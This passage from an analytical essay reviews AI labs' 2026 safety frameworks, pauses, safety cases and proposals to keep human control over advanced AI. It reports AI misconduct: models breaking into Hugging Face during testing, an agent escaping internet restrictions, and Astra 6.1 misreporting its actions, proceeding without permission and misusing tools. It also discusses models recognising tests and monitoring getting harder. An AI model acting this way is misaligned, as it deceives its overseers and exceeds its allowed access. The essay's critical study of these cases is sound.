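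According to Fortune (2026), this was the first time OpenAI had paused aspects of AI development over safety, and its framework had committed it to a pause at the Critical level. This is good evidence that a threshold can change what a company does. However, the threshold did not prevent the break-in at Hugging Face in July, before OpenAI had classed any model as Critical. Models below that level carried out the attack while OpenAI was testing them, and Astra was not involved.

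OpenAI has also raised the level of risk at which it is willing to release a model. Fortune (2025) reported that the company had previously ruled out releasing anything above "medium" risk. In April 2025, OpenAI said it would consider releasing high-risk models with suitable safeguards, and even a critical-risk model if a rival had already released a similar one. In September 2026, it released Astra after judging the safeguards sufficient, and limited access to the model's most advanced cyber abilities. Better safeguards may justify a higher limit, but a limit constrains a company less if the company raises it as its models approach it.

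Anthropic weakened its commitment more openly. It had promised to pause training if its models' capabilities outgrew its ability to control them, but Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that Anthropic rolled back that promise in February 2026. Anthropic argues in the revised policy that if one developer paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, the result could be "a world that is less safe". This concern is reasonable, especially if the company that pauses is more careful than its rivals, but every company can make the same argument, and if they all accept it, none of them will pause.

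### Safety cases and the proposals of late 2026

In late September 2026, OpenAI again paused training and testing of its most capable models after an agent got through a gap in its internet restrictions. It also scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* quotes an article in which OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model was less honest than its predecessor about what it had done. The model also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools even when this might be unsafe. The tests revealed a failure and the company acted on it, as the premise requires. This is encouraging, although OpenAI's tests could detect these faults, and the faults would also have made the model a worse product.

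OpenAI then proposed examining risks during training instead of waiting for a finished model. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on September 28, it said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documentation would be a safety case, which Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) define in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

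The change of timing matters because a model can do harm long before its release, as the Hugging Face break-in showed. Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'* reports Altman's view that the industry's older frameworks focused on deploying finished models and that companies now need tools for developing them safely.

OpenAI's guidelines cover alignment training, containment and monitoring. 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report, describes the procedure:

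- A member of another team writes a dissenting report that looks for holes in the safety case, and the training team has to respond.
- Senior leaders, including the chief scientist and the head of safety, review the case, and any one of them can veto the run.
- Training stops automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time.
- If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, a plan to pause all the affected runs takes effect.

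The guidelines also call for tracking whether models recognise tests and change their behaviour. These checks are useful, particularly the dissenting report, which gives somebody a reason to look for failures that the training team would rather not find. But the reviewers work for the company that wants to train the model, and they have to infer the behaviour of a model that doesn't exist yet from tests on existing ones. OpenAI calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that unexpected complexity at each new level of capability makes them hard to build as rigorously as in aviation or nuclear power.

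By November, OpenAI said it was using safety cases and requiring a safety review before a model moved from research to internal use and from there to public release. It had also decided to run frontier training without live internet access. These are substantial repairs to the summer's weaknesses, although the evidence that they work comes mainly from OpenAI.

On November 30, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed limits on how intelligent AI systems become relative to people. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before crossing each threshold, and the limits could rise as safety techniques and human abilities improved. OpenAI's reason is that people might be unable to control even a perfectly aligned system if it were far beyond their understanding.

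The first threshold would depend on whether people can still monitor the models, which OpenAI says has become harder as the models have grown more capable. Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026) traces the proposal to an essay Pachocki published eight days earlier, which called on developers to agree what improvements in monitoring they need before each threshold. It is difficult to know when a model has reached a threshold. OpenAI favours using perplexity together with other evaluations, but perplexity barely reflected the progress from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2. A threshold based mainly on perplexity could miss another gain of that size.

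OpenAI also wants its rivals to adopt common standards, because its September pause came "at a real competitive cost". Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were reportedly planning a joint standards body for early 2027. Until such a body exists and its members accept its decisions, a company that finds a serious failure must decide for itself how far it is willing to fall behind its rivals while fixing it.
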